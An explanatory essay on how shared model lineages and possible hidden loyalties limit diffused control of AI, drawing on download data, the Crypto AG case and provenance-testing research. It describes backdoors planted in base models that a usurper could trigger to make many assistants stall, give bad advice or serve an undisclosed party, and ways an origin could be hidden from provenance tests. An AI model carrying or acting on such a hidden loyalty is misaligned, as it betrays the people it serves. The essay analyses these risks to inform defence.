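# Model monoculture and hidden loyalties as limits on diffused control of AI

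## Having an AI system and controlling it

Diffused control of artificial intelligence (AI) means that many people, companies and governments each decide what their own AI systems do, and no one else can override them all. Some technologists hope it will protect against tyranny, reasoning that if everyone has a capable and obedient AI, nobody can use AI to dominate the rest. The main reason for doubt is that the systems have common origins. A handful of organisations train the large models on which many others depend, and those models run on chips from a few suppliers. The resulting systems may form a monoculture, a population so alike in origin or behaviour that its members tend to fail together. They may also share a hidden loyalty, which someone put into a model they all derive from so that they would serve an undisclosed party. In either case, control of AI would be less widespread than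 possession of it.

### How a model reaches its holder

The developer is the organisation that trains a model from scratch. The holder is the person, company or government that uses and relies on an AI system. Several steps lie between the two, and a fault can enter at any of them.

A language model consists mainly of its weights, billions of numbers that determine its output for a given input. A developer begins with random weights and a vast collection of text. The model predicts the next fragment of a passage, and a program compares the prediction with the real text and shifts the weights slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. Repeating this over trillions of fragments produces a base model. The process takes thousands of specialised chips and a great deal of money, so few organisations do it.

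A base model continues text and makes a poor assistant. Fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller set of data such as requests paired with good answers, turns it into a usable one. Because fine-tuning starts from the existing weights, the model keeps much of what it learned before. Fine-tuning is also cheap enough that companies and hobbyists with no link to the developer do it themselves, for example to make a model better at legal advice or Swahili. A derivative is a model made from another by further training, compression or merging.

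Distillation is a less direct form of descent. Ars Technica's *With new open models, Meta pitches another reboot* (2026) describes it as using an existing model to train a new one. The existing model, or teacher, answers a large number of prompts, and the new model, or student, trains on the answers. The student doesn't need the teacher's weights, so it can learn from a model whose developer never released them. A base model and all the models derived or distilled from it form a lineage.

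The holder of a finished model either sends requests over the internet to a copy on the machines of the developer or a cloud company, or downloads weights that the developer has published. A model with published weights is called "open-weight". A developer can publish the weights without releasing everything used to make the model. Users can download and alter Muse Glimmer, an open-weight model that Meta announced in August 2026, but they do not get all its ingredients, as The Nightly's *What you need to know from Mark Zuckerberg’s 6500-word vision* pointed out.

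### The case for wide possession

Even dictators need soldiers, civil servants and workers, and their power is limited because any of these people can refuse to cooperate. The research organisation Forethought argues in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that advanced AI could remove this restraint by replacing them with systems loyal to one person. If so, widely held AI might provide a new restraint. Forethought leans some way towards this remedy, recommending that developers share capabilities with several independent parties and that governments buy military AI from more than one provider.

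Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, has made the broadest public case for open-source AI. In a 2024 essay, quoted in LWN's *Zuckerberg*, he wrote that it would keep power from concentrating in a small number of companies. He argued that as long as everyone has models of a similar generation, governments and institutions with more computing power can check bad actors with less. TIME paired this argument with a reply from Hamza Tariq Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with AI risk, that not all large actors are benevolent. The reply is a good one, because Zuckerberg relies on actors with more computing power to restrain those with less, and doesn't explain what would restrain the most powerful.

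In Meta's *The Future is for Everyone*, published in August 2026, Zuckerberg argues that safety comes from giving as many people and businesses as possible their own agents, which would "check and compete with each other". If only one person had a superintelligent lawyer, he writes, that person would have an unfair advantage in court even when wrong on the merits, but if everyone had one, courts would be fairer than they are today. He reasons the same way about cybersecurity and business. His plan requires agents to obey the people they serve. AI developers use the word "alignment" for making a system's aims match what people intend. Zuckerberg complains that most laboratories use it to enforce a centralised set of values, and he wants it to mean that an agent shares the goals of the person it serves.

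Boaz Barak, a computer scientist who works on AI safety, wants a similar outcome but is less confident that it will happen. In *All Watched Over* (Windows on Theory, 2026), he writes that no party should have a monopoly on intelligence, including governments, safety-conscious laboratories and AI itself. His model is the American system of checks and balances, which he argues did not depend on presidents being saints. But he notes that the personal computer gave power to individuals because computers became small and cheap, whereas AI improves with more chips, data and electricity and so moves into ever larger data centres, which could make concentration the default. He concludes that people who want a decentralised future have to build distribution into how they make and deploy AI.

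Much of this is hard to dispute. A ruler with sole access to powerful AI is worse than one whose opponents have it too. But Zuckerberg's courtroom example depends on each lawyer working for the client. If all the lawyers had trained at one school that taught them to lose a certain kind of case, giving everybody a lawyer would not make the courts fair.

### Three conditions of control

Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher who has argued for decentralised AI for decades, shared the aim of Zuckerberg's essay. But on the day it appeared, according to Shimabukuro (2026), he argued that a balance of power among a system's users differs from a balance of power over the system itself. The phrase "access is not power" in Serious Insights' commentary *Mark Zuckerberg's AI Future* makes the same point.

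Possession of an AI system is easy to establish because the holder has either the model file or an account. Control requires more and can usefully be divided into three conditions.

- The system does what its holder asks when it matters, including when somebody powerful would prefer that it did not.
- Nobody else can stop or redirect it.
- The holder can find a fault in it and repair it.

A company that runs an AI assistant on its own servers can interfere with it, even if the assistant has obeyed its user for years. The company can suspend the account, replace the model or change its standing instructions, and a government can order the company to do any of these. Meta promises a private mode in which neither Meta nor any other provider could see a user's information. That would be a large change, since Meta AI's current policies let the company train on nearly every interaction, according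 to Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026), although Meta recently added an incognito mode. The private mode would protect users' privacy, but a provider may still be able to end a conversation it cannot read.

Downloaded weights are much better protected against interference, at least if the holder also owns the machine, because no one else can recall the file. Faults remain difficult to repair because an engineer cannot find them by reading through the weights, as they could with code. The holder can retrain the model, but without the original data and training code it is hard to know what to look for, or whether the retraining removed it. The holder also has no reason to look for a fault that never shows in ordinary use.

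### A million assistants and one week

In a hypothetical country, a million citizens rely on obedient AI assistants to check official claims, organise strikes, draft court petitions and guard their accounts against intruders. A usurper calculates that he can seize power if fewer than 100,000 of the assistants work properly during a particular week. Even without supporting him, the rest can help him succeed if they stall, mislay messages or give bad advice until the army and the ministries have accepted the new order. Forethought note that coups have succeeded with just a few battalions where the plotters could keep other forces from intervening, and a week of confusion would likewise keep the citizens from intervening.

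Suppose first that each of the 1,000,000 assistants has a separate origin, and that the usurper has given each an independent 80 per cent chance of failing that week. On average, 200,000 would still work. The standard deviation, which measures how far the total is likely to stray from that average, is the square root of 1,000,000 × 0.8 × 0.2, or 400. A total under 100,000 would be more than 250 standard deviations below the average, so it will not happen.

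Suppose instead that all the assistants descend from one base model, and that there is a 1 per cent chance the model contains a flaw which the usurper knows about and can trigger everywhere. He then has a 1 per cent chance of silencing all the assistants, even if there are a hundred million of them. Adding more holders doesn't reduce that chance, but adding unrelated base models does. If five such models each supplied 200,000 assistants, he would need a flaw in all five, and at 1 per cent each the odds of that are one in ten billion. This calculation assumes that the flaws are independent. If all five models had learned from the same teacher model, or ran on the same make of chip, a single flaw could affect all of them, and his chance could rise back towards 1 per cent.

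Zuckerberg writes that the balance of power would improve further if several leading laboratories had models with different values that could check each other. He treats this variety as an addition to a balance that wide distribution has already created, but in the example above the balance depends almost entirely on variety. He also defends distillation, on the principle that anyone may learn from whatever they can observe. If developers freely train on one another's outputs, their models may become more alike, even if there are many brands.

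Zuckerberg also argues, less convincingly, that if billions of people use and scrutinise personal agents, developers will have solved alignment to individuals' interests. This is plausible for everyday faults, since users complain and leave. But if a flaw appears only after a signal that nobody has yet sent, good behaviour before then is no evidence against it, even if a million assistants have worked without trouble for three years, or about a billion days in total.

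The example favours the usurper in some respects. Citizens organised strikes long before they had AI assistants, and how much they would lose in that week depends on how far they had let older habits lapse. The usurper must also find or plant the flaw and keep it secret until he needs it. A Cold War case suggests that the secrecy, at least, is achievable.

### Crypto AG

Crypto AG was a Swiss company that sold governments machines for encrypting messages to their embassies, spies and soldiers. *The intelligence coup of the century* (Miller, 2020), published in the Washington Post, tells the company's story from internal histories by the American Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) and its West German counterpart, the BND. In June 1970 the two agencies agreed to buy the firm for about $5.75 million. A law firm in Liechtenstein hid their names, and only one member of the new board knew of the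 CIA's part. When the BND withdrew in the early 1990s, the CIA bought its share and continued the operation until 2018.

More than 120 countries used Crypto machines between the 1950s and the 2000s, and the files list at least 62 customers, including Iran, India, Pakistan, Argentina and the Vatican. The company made secure models for friendly governments and rigged ones for the rest. An electronic cipher machine disguises a message with a stream of characters that looks random. In the rigged machines, the stream repeated itself soon enough for the National Security Agency (NSA), the American code-breaking service, to work out the pattern, at times in seconds. The agencies could read 80 to 90 per cent of Iran's communications. For parts of the 1980s, roughly 40 per cent of the foreign government messages the NSA decoded came from Crypto machines.

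The customers had reason to be suspicious but mostly failed to act. In 1982, Argentina became convinced that its equipment had helped the British in the Falklands War. Crypto sent Kjell-Ove Widman, a mathematician secretly working for the agencies, who blamed an outdated speech scrambler and told the Argentines that their main machine was unbreakable. Argentina kept buying from Crypto. Iran began to worry in 1986, after President Reagan revealed too much about intercepted Libyan messages, but waited six years to act. Testing would not have helped much, because the agencies required that the weaknesses be "undetectable by usual statistical tests" and easy to pass off as human error. The full story of Crypto's ownership came out in February 2020, fifty years after the sale.

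People who understood the designs found the weaknesses. Two of Crypto's engineers concluded that they could break one machine by comparing 100 characters of encrypted text with the original message. Another engineer, Peter Frutiger, apparently repaired the Syrian government's machines on his own initiative. The NSA complained that it could no longer read Syrian traffic, and the company fired him in 1977.

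The CIA and BND histories are flattering to the people who ran the operation, so their boasts should be read with some caution, but official sources have confirmed the central facts. The GPDel, the Swiss parliament's oversight body for the intelligence services, obtained the CIA history and had no doubt that it was authentic, though it found errors in the details about Switzerland. In *Fall Crypto AG* (2020), the GPDel also reports that Swiss foreign intelligence had reliable information about Crypto's ownership and weak machines from autumn 1993. The GPDel believes that Crypto never supplied weak machines to the Swiss authorities. One reason it gives is that those authorities could examine the security of what they bought, or even influence the design, which is possible only with suppliers who develop and build their equipment in Switzerland. Switzerland could therefore meet the repair condition,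 unlike most of Crypto's other customers.

### The objection in five premises

The argument against relying on wide possession of AI systems is that counting holders overstates how widely control has spread.

1. Wide possession is a check on would-be rulers only if the systems keep serving their holders in a conflict.
2. Most systems descend from a few base models or depend on a few suppliers.
3. What lies in the source passes to what people make from it.
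4. Someone can exploit it across many systems at once, or it can make many systems fail at once.
5. Holders cannot find and remove it in time.

The premise about conflict is close to a definition of a check, and supporters of diffusion can accept it. The others are factual claims that may be true to different degrees. The Crypto AG case shows that many governments can depend on one supplier, but the Soviet Union and China distrusted the firm and never bought from it, and the most powerful holders of AI may be as careful. The case has little bearing on inheritance, since nobody made new cipher machines by retraining old ones. Forethought rely on inheritance when they warn that an entire AI workforce could derive from a few compromised systems. But fine-tuning changes a model's weights, and experiments are needed to determine whether a planted behaviour survives the change.

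The Crypto AG case is a weaker precedent for exploiting a hidden loyalty than for keeping one undetected. Crypto's owners read their customers' messages, sometimes with serious consequences, but the machines kept working. The usurper in the thought experiment has to make a million assistants fail in the same week, which is harder to arrange and much easier to notice. The case is most troubling as evidence about detection, because governments with their own cryptographers, and in some cases strong suspicions, kept using the machines for years.

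The argument also applies to a flaw that a developer leaves in a base model by accident, provided that the flaw spreads to the derivatives and someone hostile finds it before the holders do.

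## How many separate models there are, and how origin is traced

Hugging Face, the website where most developers of open-weight models publish them, held 2.96 million public models by the end of July 2026. A great many are adaptations of other models, and most are hardly used, so the total doesn't contradict the premise that most systems descend from a few base models. Just 1.5 per cent of the models accounted for 99.2 per cent of all downloads, and 85.6 per cent had fewer than 200 downloads in their lifetimes, according to *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”*, a Chinese summary of Hugging Face's summer 2026 report by 华尔街见闻 (Wallstreetcn).

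### Who makes the models that others build on

In *The ATOM Report*, Lambert and Brand (2026) tracked downloads of about 1,500 prominent language models released since ChatGPT, excluding image generators and other specialised tools. Hugging Face gave them monthly download records for the leading developers up to July 2025, and after that their own program logged every model's total daily. By March 2026 they had counted 2.04 billion downloads. Qwen models, made by the Chinese company Alibaba, accounted for 942 million (46 per cent), and Meta's Llama models for 476 million (23 per cent). Lambert and Brand also give a total of "over 3 billion" for the same models without explaining the difference. Their regional figures add up to the smaller total. If the larger total were correct, Qwen's share would be closer to 31 per cent.

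The choice of which model to build on is even more concentrated. Lambert and Brand counted new derivatives each month, using the tag in which an uploader names the parent model. They excluded derivatives with five or fewer downloads and files that only repackage a model to run on a personal computer. Qwen's share of new derivatives rose from 1 per cent in January 2024 to 69 per cent in February 2026. Before Qwen, the leaders included the French company Mistral, which peaked at 57 per cent in December 2023, and Meta, which peaked at 44 per cent in August 2024. No developer has kept the lead for long, but one model family has usually accounted for a large share of new derivatives.

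Lambert and Brand first gathered their data to argue for more investment in open models, but Hugging Face's own figures support their findings. In its summer report, as quoted by Constellation Research, Hugging Face counted 151,448 derivatives of Qwen models and 82,506 of Google's, with Qwen's total 2.6 times Meta's. Qwen was gaining 180 to 210 derivatives a day, enough to pass 170,000 by the end of November. Hugging Face's autumn report did put it above 170,000, according to 凤凰网 (Phoenix), in *Hugging Face报告* (2026). Alibaba told Fortune (2026) that Qwen had more than 300,000 derivatives, about twice Hugging Face's count at the time. The lower figure is safer because Alibaba has an obvious reason to count generously.

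National labels can hide these shared origins. 华尔街见闻 reports that most open models with over 100 billion parameters (individual weights) released by American organisations in the first seven months of 2026 were fine-tuned, compressed or converted versions of Chinese models. The exceptions included Nvidia's Nemotron 3 series and Inkling, from the start-up Thinking Machines Lab. A buyer who chose one American and one Chinese model of that size could easily have ended up with two versions of the same model.

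Downloads look less concentrated when every kind of model is counted, including those for images, speech and video. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki, Lund and colleagues, 2025) uses Hugging Face's internal records from June 2020 to August 2025, which cover 851,000 models and 2.2 billion downloads. It credits each download of an adapted model to the developer of the original, identified by tracing the adapted model's declared parents. Google, Meta and OpenAI together accounted for between 40 and 60 per cent of downloads before late 2022. Since then, developers outside the top 20 have increased their share of downloads from about 20 per cent to more than half, although the paper also found concentration rising again in 2025, with DeepSeek and Qwen gaining.

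The two studies disagree mostly because they count different things. Hobbyists and small groups make a large share of the image models, but a variety of image generators would not help citizens whose assistants draft court petitions or check official claims. Those assistants rely on language models, and the figures for language models show much less variety.

### What the counts miss

Download counts are a poor measure of how many people use a model. Lambert and Brand count any request for a model's files, so a company that downloads a model once and serves it to a million customers counts the same as a student who tries it for an afternoon. Software also downloads models automatically. Longpre and colleagues point out that vLLM, a popular program for running language models, downloads a small model called OPT-125M as part of its own testing. Hugging Face's internal records reduce this problem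 by counting at most one download per user per model per day. Longpre and colleagues also ignored downloads of models more than a year old, because outdated programs keep requesting them long after people have switched to better ones.

Models with under a billion parameters account for 83 per cent of downloads for which the model's size is known, and those with over 100 billion account for 1 per cent. A download chart therefore barely shows the models most useful to an army or a ministry.

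Model use can also be measured by how much text each model processes. OpenRouter, a service that passes customers' requests to many different models, gave Lambert and Brand this data for the ten most used open models each month. In June 2025 DeepSeek handled 75.6 per cent of that text. By January 2026 it handled 31.1 per cent, and Xiaomi, which had released its model only the month before, handled 27.2 per cent. Qwen, which dominated downloads, was not among the leaders. Longpre and colleagues reasonably decided against using OpenRouter because its customers and selection of models are unrepresentative. Still, the data suggest that a ranking by downloads can be badly wrong about which large models people use, and that the leaders among those models can change within months.

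A different problem with counts of derivatives is that they overlap. In Hugging Face's summer report, Unsloth is the third-largest source of derivatives, after Qwen and Google. Unsloth is an account that publishes compressed and ready-to-train versions of other developers' models, including many versions of Qwen. A model fine-tuned from Unsloth's copy of Qwen has Unsloth as its parent and Qwen as its grandparent, and a count may include it under either or both. The published totals therefore can't be added up and treated as shares of a whole.

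Many derivatives also involve no new training. The AI Wire's *Hugging Face Hub analysis* (2026), a summary of the summer report, reports 28,531 conversions of Qwen models to GGUF, a file format for running models on ordinary computers. Qwen made only 54 of them. If the derivative total includes all these conversions, they are nearly a fifth of it. Lambert and Brand sensibly leave such files out because they wanted to know what developers choose to build on. The conversions matter more than any other derivative to someone worried about a shared flaw, because a converted file is the parent model with only some numerical precision changed.

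The largest gap in the Hugging Face data is closed models, which users reach over the internet and never download. Hugging Face also has no record of what companies do with open models on their own machines. Concentration among closed models doesn't depend on shared ancestry, because all the customers of one version use the same weights. The figures for open models probably understate how many people share a model, since they leave out everyone who uses a closed one.

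### The effective number of lineages

Economists have long had to describe markets in which a few large firms compete with many tiny ones, and their method works for lineages too. Take each lineage's share of all holders, square it, and add up the squares. The effective number of lineages is one divided by that sum:

effective number = 1 ÷ (s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²)

If four lineages have 50, 25, 15 and 10 per cent of the holders, the squares of those shares are 0.25, 0.0625, 0.0225 and 0.01. They add up to 0.345, and one divided by 0.345 is about 2.9, so the four lineages are about as diverse as 2.9 lineages of equal size. The sum is also the probability, 34.5 per cent, that two holders picked at random depend on the same lineage. Adding a hundred lineages with a handful of users each would barely change either number, but it would raise a plain count from 4 to 104.

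Longpre and colleagues use the same sum of squares, the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index. In 2021 it was between about 0.3 and 0.6, depending on whether they grouped models by developer or by country, which gives an effective number between about 1.7 and 3.3. For language models, the download shares in *The ATOM Report* give an effective number of roughly 3.5. The shares of new derivatives in February 2026, with Qwen at 69 per cent and Meta and Google at around a tenth each, give about 2. The Stochastic Parrot's *Open Weights, Counted* (2026), an automated site whose figures deserve some caution, traces copies back to their originals and puts Qwen at 51 per cent of language-model downloads in September 2026, which implies an effective number below 4.

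These calculations count each developer as one lineage, which may be too few when the concern is accidents. Alibaba's Qwen3 alone comprises 66 models, and Alibaba has trained several generations of base models. An accident in training one base model need not affect the others. But counting by developer is right for deliberate tampering, because someone inside Alibaba could plant a behaviour in release after release.

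Hidden connections between models lower the effective number of lineages. Suppose that in the four-lineage example the developer with 15 per cent had trained its model on outputs from the model with 50 per cent. If this passed on the flaw in question, the two would count as a single lineage with 65 per cent, and the effective number would fall from 2.9 to 2.0. The base-model tags would probably not show the connection.

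The effective number also doesn't show how many flaws a usurper needs. With shares of 50, 25, 15 and 10 per cent, one flaw in the largest lineage disables half of all systems. To leave fewer than a tenth working, as in the example of the million assistants, he needs a flaw in all four. If each has an independent 1 per cent chance of containing one, he has a 1 in 100 chance of being able to disable half, and a 1 in 100 million chance of being able to disable them all. A society that can resist with a tenth of its assistants working is therefore in a far better position than one that needs most of them, even if both have the same mix of models.

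### Cursor and Composer 2

All of these figures depend on knowing which model came from which, and a well-known case shows how easily that information can be left out. On 19 March 2026, Cursor, an American company that makes an AI-assisted program for writing software, announced a coding model called Composer 2 and advertised it as performing close to the best models available. The announcement did not mention that Composer 2 was built from another developer's model.

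Within about a day, a developer inspecting the traffic between Cursor's software and its servers found that the model's internal name contained "kimi-k2p5-rl". Kimi K2.5 is an open-weight model from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, and "rl" usually stands for reinforcement learning, a kind of training in which a model attempts tasks and a program rewards the successful attempts. The developer posted the name online, and Cursor confirmed that Composer 2 had an open-source base. Cursor co-founder Aman Sanger said it was a mistake not to have disclosed this from the start. Moonshot congratulated Cursor and said that Cursor had used Kimi under an authorised commercial arrangement.

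To make Composer 2, Cursor trained Kimi K2.5 further on text and code, then used reinforcement learning on realistic programming tasks. Lee Robinson, a Cursor executive, said that only about a quarter of the computing power behind the final model had gone into the base, and that Composer 2 scored very differently from Kimi on tests. This is a reasonable defence of the product, but a customer who had bought both models in order to have two unrelated ones would have had two from the same lineage. Experiments would be needed to find out whether anything undesirable in the base would survive further training that used three times as much computing power as the base did.

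The discovery depended on luck. If Cursor had given the model a neutral internal name, as a company trying to hide its origin would, the network traffic would not have revealed where it came from. Composer 2 is a closed model, so outsiders had no Hugging Face page to check for a declared parent and no weights to examine. People have raised similar questions about undeclared origins over Japan's Rakuten AI 3.0 and a South Korean contest for national models.

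### Labels, bills of materials and signatures

The simplest evidence of origin is the developer's own statement. On Hugging Face, developers can state a model's origin in its model card, a page describing the model, and in a machine-readable base-model tag. Lambert and Brand relied on the tags, as do most maps of the site. Most uploaders have no reason to name the wrong parent, so a tag is usually reliable when present, but a missing tag means very little because uploaders choose what to declare.

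Popular models have these gaps too. In March 2025 the record for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, which people had downloaded 1.5 million times in the previous month, listed no base model. The name refers to both of its sources, since DeepSeek had taken a Qwen model and trained it on the outputs of its own model, R1. Even a complete tag would have been awkward, because the model inherits its weights from one developer and much of its behaviour from another. When a model has several parents, Longpre and colleagues credit the first one listed, a practical rule that assigns such a model to one family and omits the other.

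A bill of materials is a more thorough declaration, borrowed from software security. It lists a product's components with their versions and suppliers, and for an AI system it can include the base model, the training data sets and the code. Two common formats, SPDX and CycloneDX, have fields for these. A bill of materials is most useful after someone discovers a flaw. If a base model turns out to contain a backdoor, a government with bills of materials for all its systems can search them and learn within minutes which systems are affected, instead of having to ask every supplier. But the supplier writes the bill, and an entry reading "Composer 2, made by Cursor" would have been accurate without identifying the base model.

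A cryptographic signature is stronger evidence than a declaration, but it covers less. To sign a model, the developer runs its files through a hash function, which produces a short string that changes completely if even one weight changes. The developer then combines this string with a secret key to make the signature. Anyone can use the matching public key to check that the secret key's owner signed the files and that they have not changed since. In April 2025, the Open Source Security Foundation, an industry group, released the first stable version of a tool for signing models.

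A valid signature proves who released a file and that nobody has altered it since, so it protects against an intruder who replaces the model on a download site with a tampered one. It does not show what the developer trained the model to do. If the developer planted a backdoor before signing, the signature would still be valid, just as Crypto AG could have put genuine signatures on every rigged machine it sold.

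A signature doesn't link a derivative model to its parent, because fine-tuning changes the weights and therefore the hash. Developers could record the link by signing a statement at each step that gives the hashes of the model they started with and the model they produced. Anyone holding the model could then trace it back to the base model. But this works only if every developer in the chain takes part and reports the starting model honestly, and developers who haven't declared a parent model are the least likely to take part.

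### Evidence in the weights

When the weights of two models are public, researchers can check whether the models are related without relying on what their developers declare. Fine-tuning usually changes the weights only slightly, so a derivative stays much closer to its parent than to a model trained from different random starting weights. To fill gaps in the family tree, researchers measure the distance between the weights of each pair of models with the same design and link the closest ones. They infer which is the parent from dates, since a parent normally appears first, and from file types, since people rarely train a compressed model further. Upload patterns also help, since a cluster of near-identical models from one account may be several experiments that branch from a common parent, or successive snapshots of a single training run, which form a line. These rules of thumb rely on how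 people usually work and can be wrong in any particular case.

Two models can share an architecture without sharing any weights, so architecture alone doesn't prove that one was derived from the other. Reka Flash 3, which its American developer trained from scratch, is listed on Hugging Face with a Llama architecture because the developer used the same arrangement of layers so that existing software could run it.

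Similar weights can also mislead if nobody knows how similar unrelated models are. In July 2025 an anonymous group calling itself HonestAGI accused Huawei of deriving its Pangu Pro model from Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 14B. The group had computed a statistic for each layer of both models and found a correlation of 0.927 between the two sets of values. Huawei denied the accusation, saying it had not built Pangu by further training another company's model. The correlation is strong evidence of derivation only if unrelated models score much lower on the same statistic.

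*Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed, Kuditipudi and colleagues, 2025) gives a way to test whether two models share an origin, based on the order of their units. A layer of a neural network contains thousands of units, and their order is arbitrary, because the network computes exactly the same thing if you shuffle them and rearrange the connections to match. The unit in position 500 of one model therefore has no special relationship with the unit in position 500 of another that started from separate random numbers. It does correspond to the unit in that position in a fine-tuned version of the same model, because fine-tuning leaves the units where they were.

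The test compares the two models, then shuffles the order of one many times and repeats the comparison each time. If the two models are independent, the chance that the original order gives a closer match than all of 999 shuffles is 1 in 1,000. This probability, called a p-value, holds whatever data the developers used for training. The researchers tried their tests on all 210 pairs among 21 open-weight models and correctly identified every pair that was not independent.

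A dishonest developer could defeat the basic test by shuffling the model's units before release, which doesn't affect its performance. The researchers devised another test for this case, which first matches units between the two models by comparing their responses to the same inputs. Unlike the basic test, it doesn't give an exact probability, though in their experiments it behaved as if it did. It also works between models of different shapes, and could identify which parts of Llama 3.1 8B Meta had kept when it cut that model down to make Llama 3.2 3B.

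For open-weight models, these tests make undeclared fine-tuning hard to hide from anyone who runs them. But they only show whether two models share a random starting point. A student model that began from its own random numbers and learned everything from a teacher's outputs will pass as independent of the teacher. So will two separately initialized models trained on the same contaminated data. Passing the tests therefore rules out a shared starting point as the way a flaw could have spread, but not distillation or shared training data.

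### Evidence in the outputs

Customers of closed models can't compare weights, so they must compare outputs. Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025), in *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, test whether one model derives from another by giving both the same prompts and counting how often they choose the same next token. Unrelated models also agree fairly often, since most competent models will follow "the capital of France is" with "Paris". The researchers therefore conclude that a model descends from the suspected parent only if it agrees with that parent significantly more often than with a set of unrelated models.

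On two collections with over 600 models in total, 90 to 95 per cent of the derivatives the method identified were real, and it found 80 to 90 per cent of those that existed. A government that wants unrelated systems should worry more about the 10 to 20 per cent of derivatives that the method misses, while a developer about to accuse a rival of breaking a licence will worry more about the 5 to 10 per cent of identifications that are wrong. The models tested had at most 4 billion parameters, whereas Kimi K2.5 has about a trillion. A company that retrained a model as heavily as Cursor did would presumably be harder to catch.

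Similar outputs are more ambiguous evidence of a model's origin than shared weights. A model may resemble another because it is a fine-tuned copy, because it was trained on the other's answers (distillation), or sometimes because both were trained on much the same data. This ambiguity is a problem in a licence dispute, because only the copy contains the developer's weights. It is less of a problem for a holder who wants to know whether two systems might fail together, since the resemblance matters whatever its cause. If both sets of weights are available, comparing them as well as the outputs helps narrow down the cause, because similar answers from models with independent weights point towards distillation or common data.

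A more exact method uses the order in which a model saw its training data. Models remember recent material slightly better than older material, and a fine-tuned copy keeps some trace of this. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (Kuditipudi, Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) tests whether a suspect model predicts the later parts of another model's training data better than the earlier parts. If the original developer shuffled the data at random, an unrelated model could show this pattern only by chance. The paper applied the test to more than 40 fine-tuned versions of two families of models. For all but six, the probability of an unrelated model showing so strong a pattern was at most about one in 100 million.

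The method needs somebody who knows the original order of the training data and can obtain the probability the suspect model assigns to a given passage, a figure many commercial services don't reveal. The researchers used Pythia and OLMo, whose developers publish their training data. Most developers don't, and they are becoming more secretive. Longpre and colleagues found that models with available training data accounted for 79.3 per cent of downloads in 2022 and 39 per cent in 2025. When the data isn't available, a holder who suspects an undeclared parent would need help from that parent's developer, who may be the party the holder is worried about.

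## When many models make the same mistake

Two models can have unrelated weights and still give the same wrong answer. Failures are correlated when systems fail together more often than they would by chance. This is different from inaccuracy, which is how often each system fails on its own. Suppose two medical assistants each misread one scan in ten. If they never misread the same scan, a patient who consults both always gets at least one correct reading, but if they misread exactly the same scans, the second opinion adds nothing. Both assistants are 90 per cent accurate in either case, so testing them separately would not reveal the difference.

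### How correlation changes the odds

If five systems each fail 10 per cent of the time and their failures are independent, all five will fail together once in 100,000 times (0.1⁵). But if three tenths of each system's failures have a shared cause, such as a gap in training data that all five developers used, that cause will arise 3 per cent of the time and make every system fail at once. The remaining failures are independent and almost never coincide, so all five fail together about 3 per cent of the time, which is 3,000 times as often. Adding more systems cannot bring the figure below 3 per cent.

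The shared cause does less damage to a majority vote. At least three of the five systems are wrong 0.9 per cent of the time when failures are independent, and 3.3 per cent of the time with the shared cause. The majority is then wrong nearly four times as often, but still less often than a single system that fails 10 per cent of the time.

A formula from statistics gives the number of independent systems that would be as informative as a correlated group. If n systems each make an estimate, and r is the correlation between the errors of any two (0 if they are unrelated, 1 if they are identical), then averaging the estimates reduces random error as much as averaging this many independent ones:

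effective number = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)r)

For a thousand systems with a correlation of 0.5, the effective number is 1,000 divided by 500.5, or about two. As n grows, the effective number approaches 1 ÷ r, so it would also be about two for a million such systems.

The formula applies to averages and can underestimate how often all the systems fail together. In the example of the five systems, the correlation between any two is about 0.28, which gives an effective number of 2.4. If they behaved like 2.4 independent systems, they would all fail together about 0.4 per cent of the time, but the true figure is 3 per cent. This matters because a usurper may need nearly every assistant to fail in the same week, and correlations between pairs aren't enough to calculate how often that would happen.

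### Why everyone may choose the same model

Monoculture can do harm even without the rare shocks people usually worry about, such as a disease that kills every plant of one variety. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) proves this using a model in which two firms each want to hire one person from the same pool. Each firm ranks the candidates using either its own evaluator or an algorithm that is available to both and more accurate than either evaluator. The firms then hire in random order, each taking its highest-ranked candidate who is still available.

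Suppose the algorithm ranks three candidates A, C, B, although B is really better than C. If both firms use it to hire one person each, they hire A and C. If one firm instead used an evaluator who put B first, they would hire A and B. When both firms use the same ranking, the second to hire repeats its mistakes, and an overlooked candidate loses the additional chance that a separate ranking would give.

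The firms use the algorithm anyway because each does better by switching to it, whatever the other does. Suppose three candidates are worth 200, 100 and 0 to an employer. In one of Kleinberg and Raghavan's ranking models, each pair of candidates in the wrong order divides a ranking's probability by a fixed factor. If that factor is 2 for the evaluators and 2.15 for the algorithm, an evaluator puts the best candidate first 57 per cent of the time and the algorithm 59 per cent. When both firms use their own evaluators, each hires someone worth 124.1 on average. If one firm switches to the algorithm, its average rises to 127.2 and its rival's drops to 123.0. The rival then does better by switching too, which leaves both firms with 123.3, less than they had before the algorithm existed.

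The loss here is under 1 per cent. In an example with different assumptions, Kleinberg and Raghavan found a loss of about 4 per cent. The effect also depends on the kind of errors in the rankings. Under one standard model it disappears, and under another, with 15 candidates, a shared ranking can be better than separate ones. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026), which bounds the losses in a related hiring market, concludes that monoculture does not seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare there.

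The theorem doesn't apply directly to citizens choosing an AI assistant, because they aren't competing for the same candidates, but they face the same incentive. Someone who picks the most accurate assistant gets the whole benefit of its accuracy and suffers almost none of the harm from reduced variety among assistants. Citizens' freedom to choose is therefore unlikely to produce variety on its own.

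### Separate authors, shared errors

Software engineers once hoped that programmers working separately would make different mistakes. N-version programming relies on this. Several teams write the same program from one specification without talking to each other, the programs run side by side, and the system uses the majority's answer. By the 1980s, a weaker form was in use on the Airbus A310, where two programs controlled the slats and flaps.

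Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested this assumption with 27 students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine. Each student wrote a program to decide from radar data whether to launch a missile interceptor. After passing 200 acceptance tests, every program ran on the same million random cases. Six programs never failed, and the rest were right more than 99 per cent of the time. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 cases, about ten times the roughly 126 expected from their individual failure rates if the failures were independent. On two cases, eight programs failed together.

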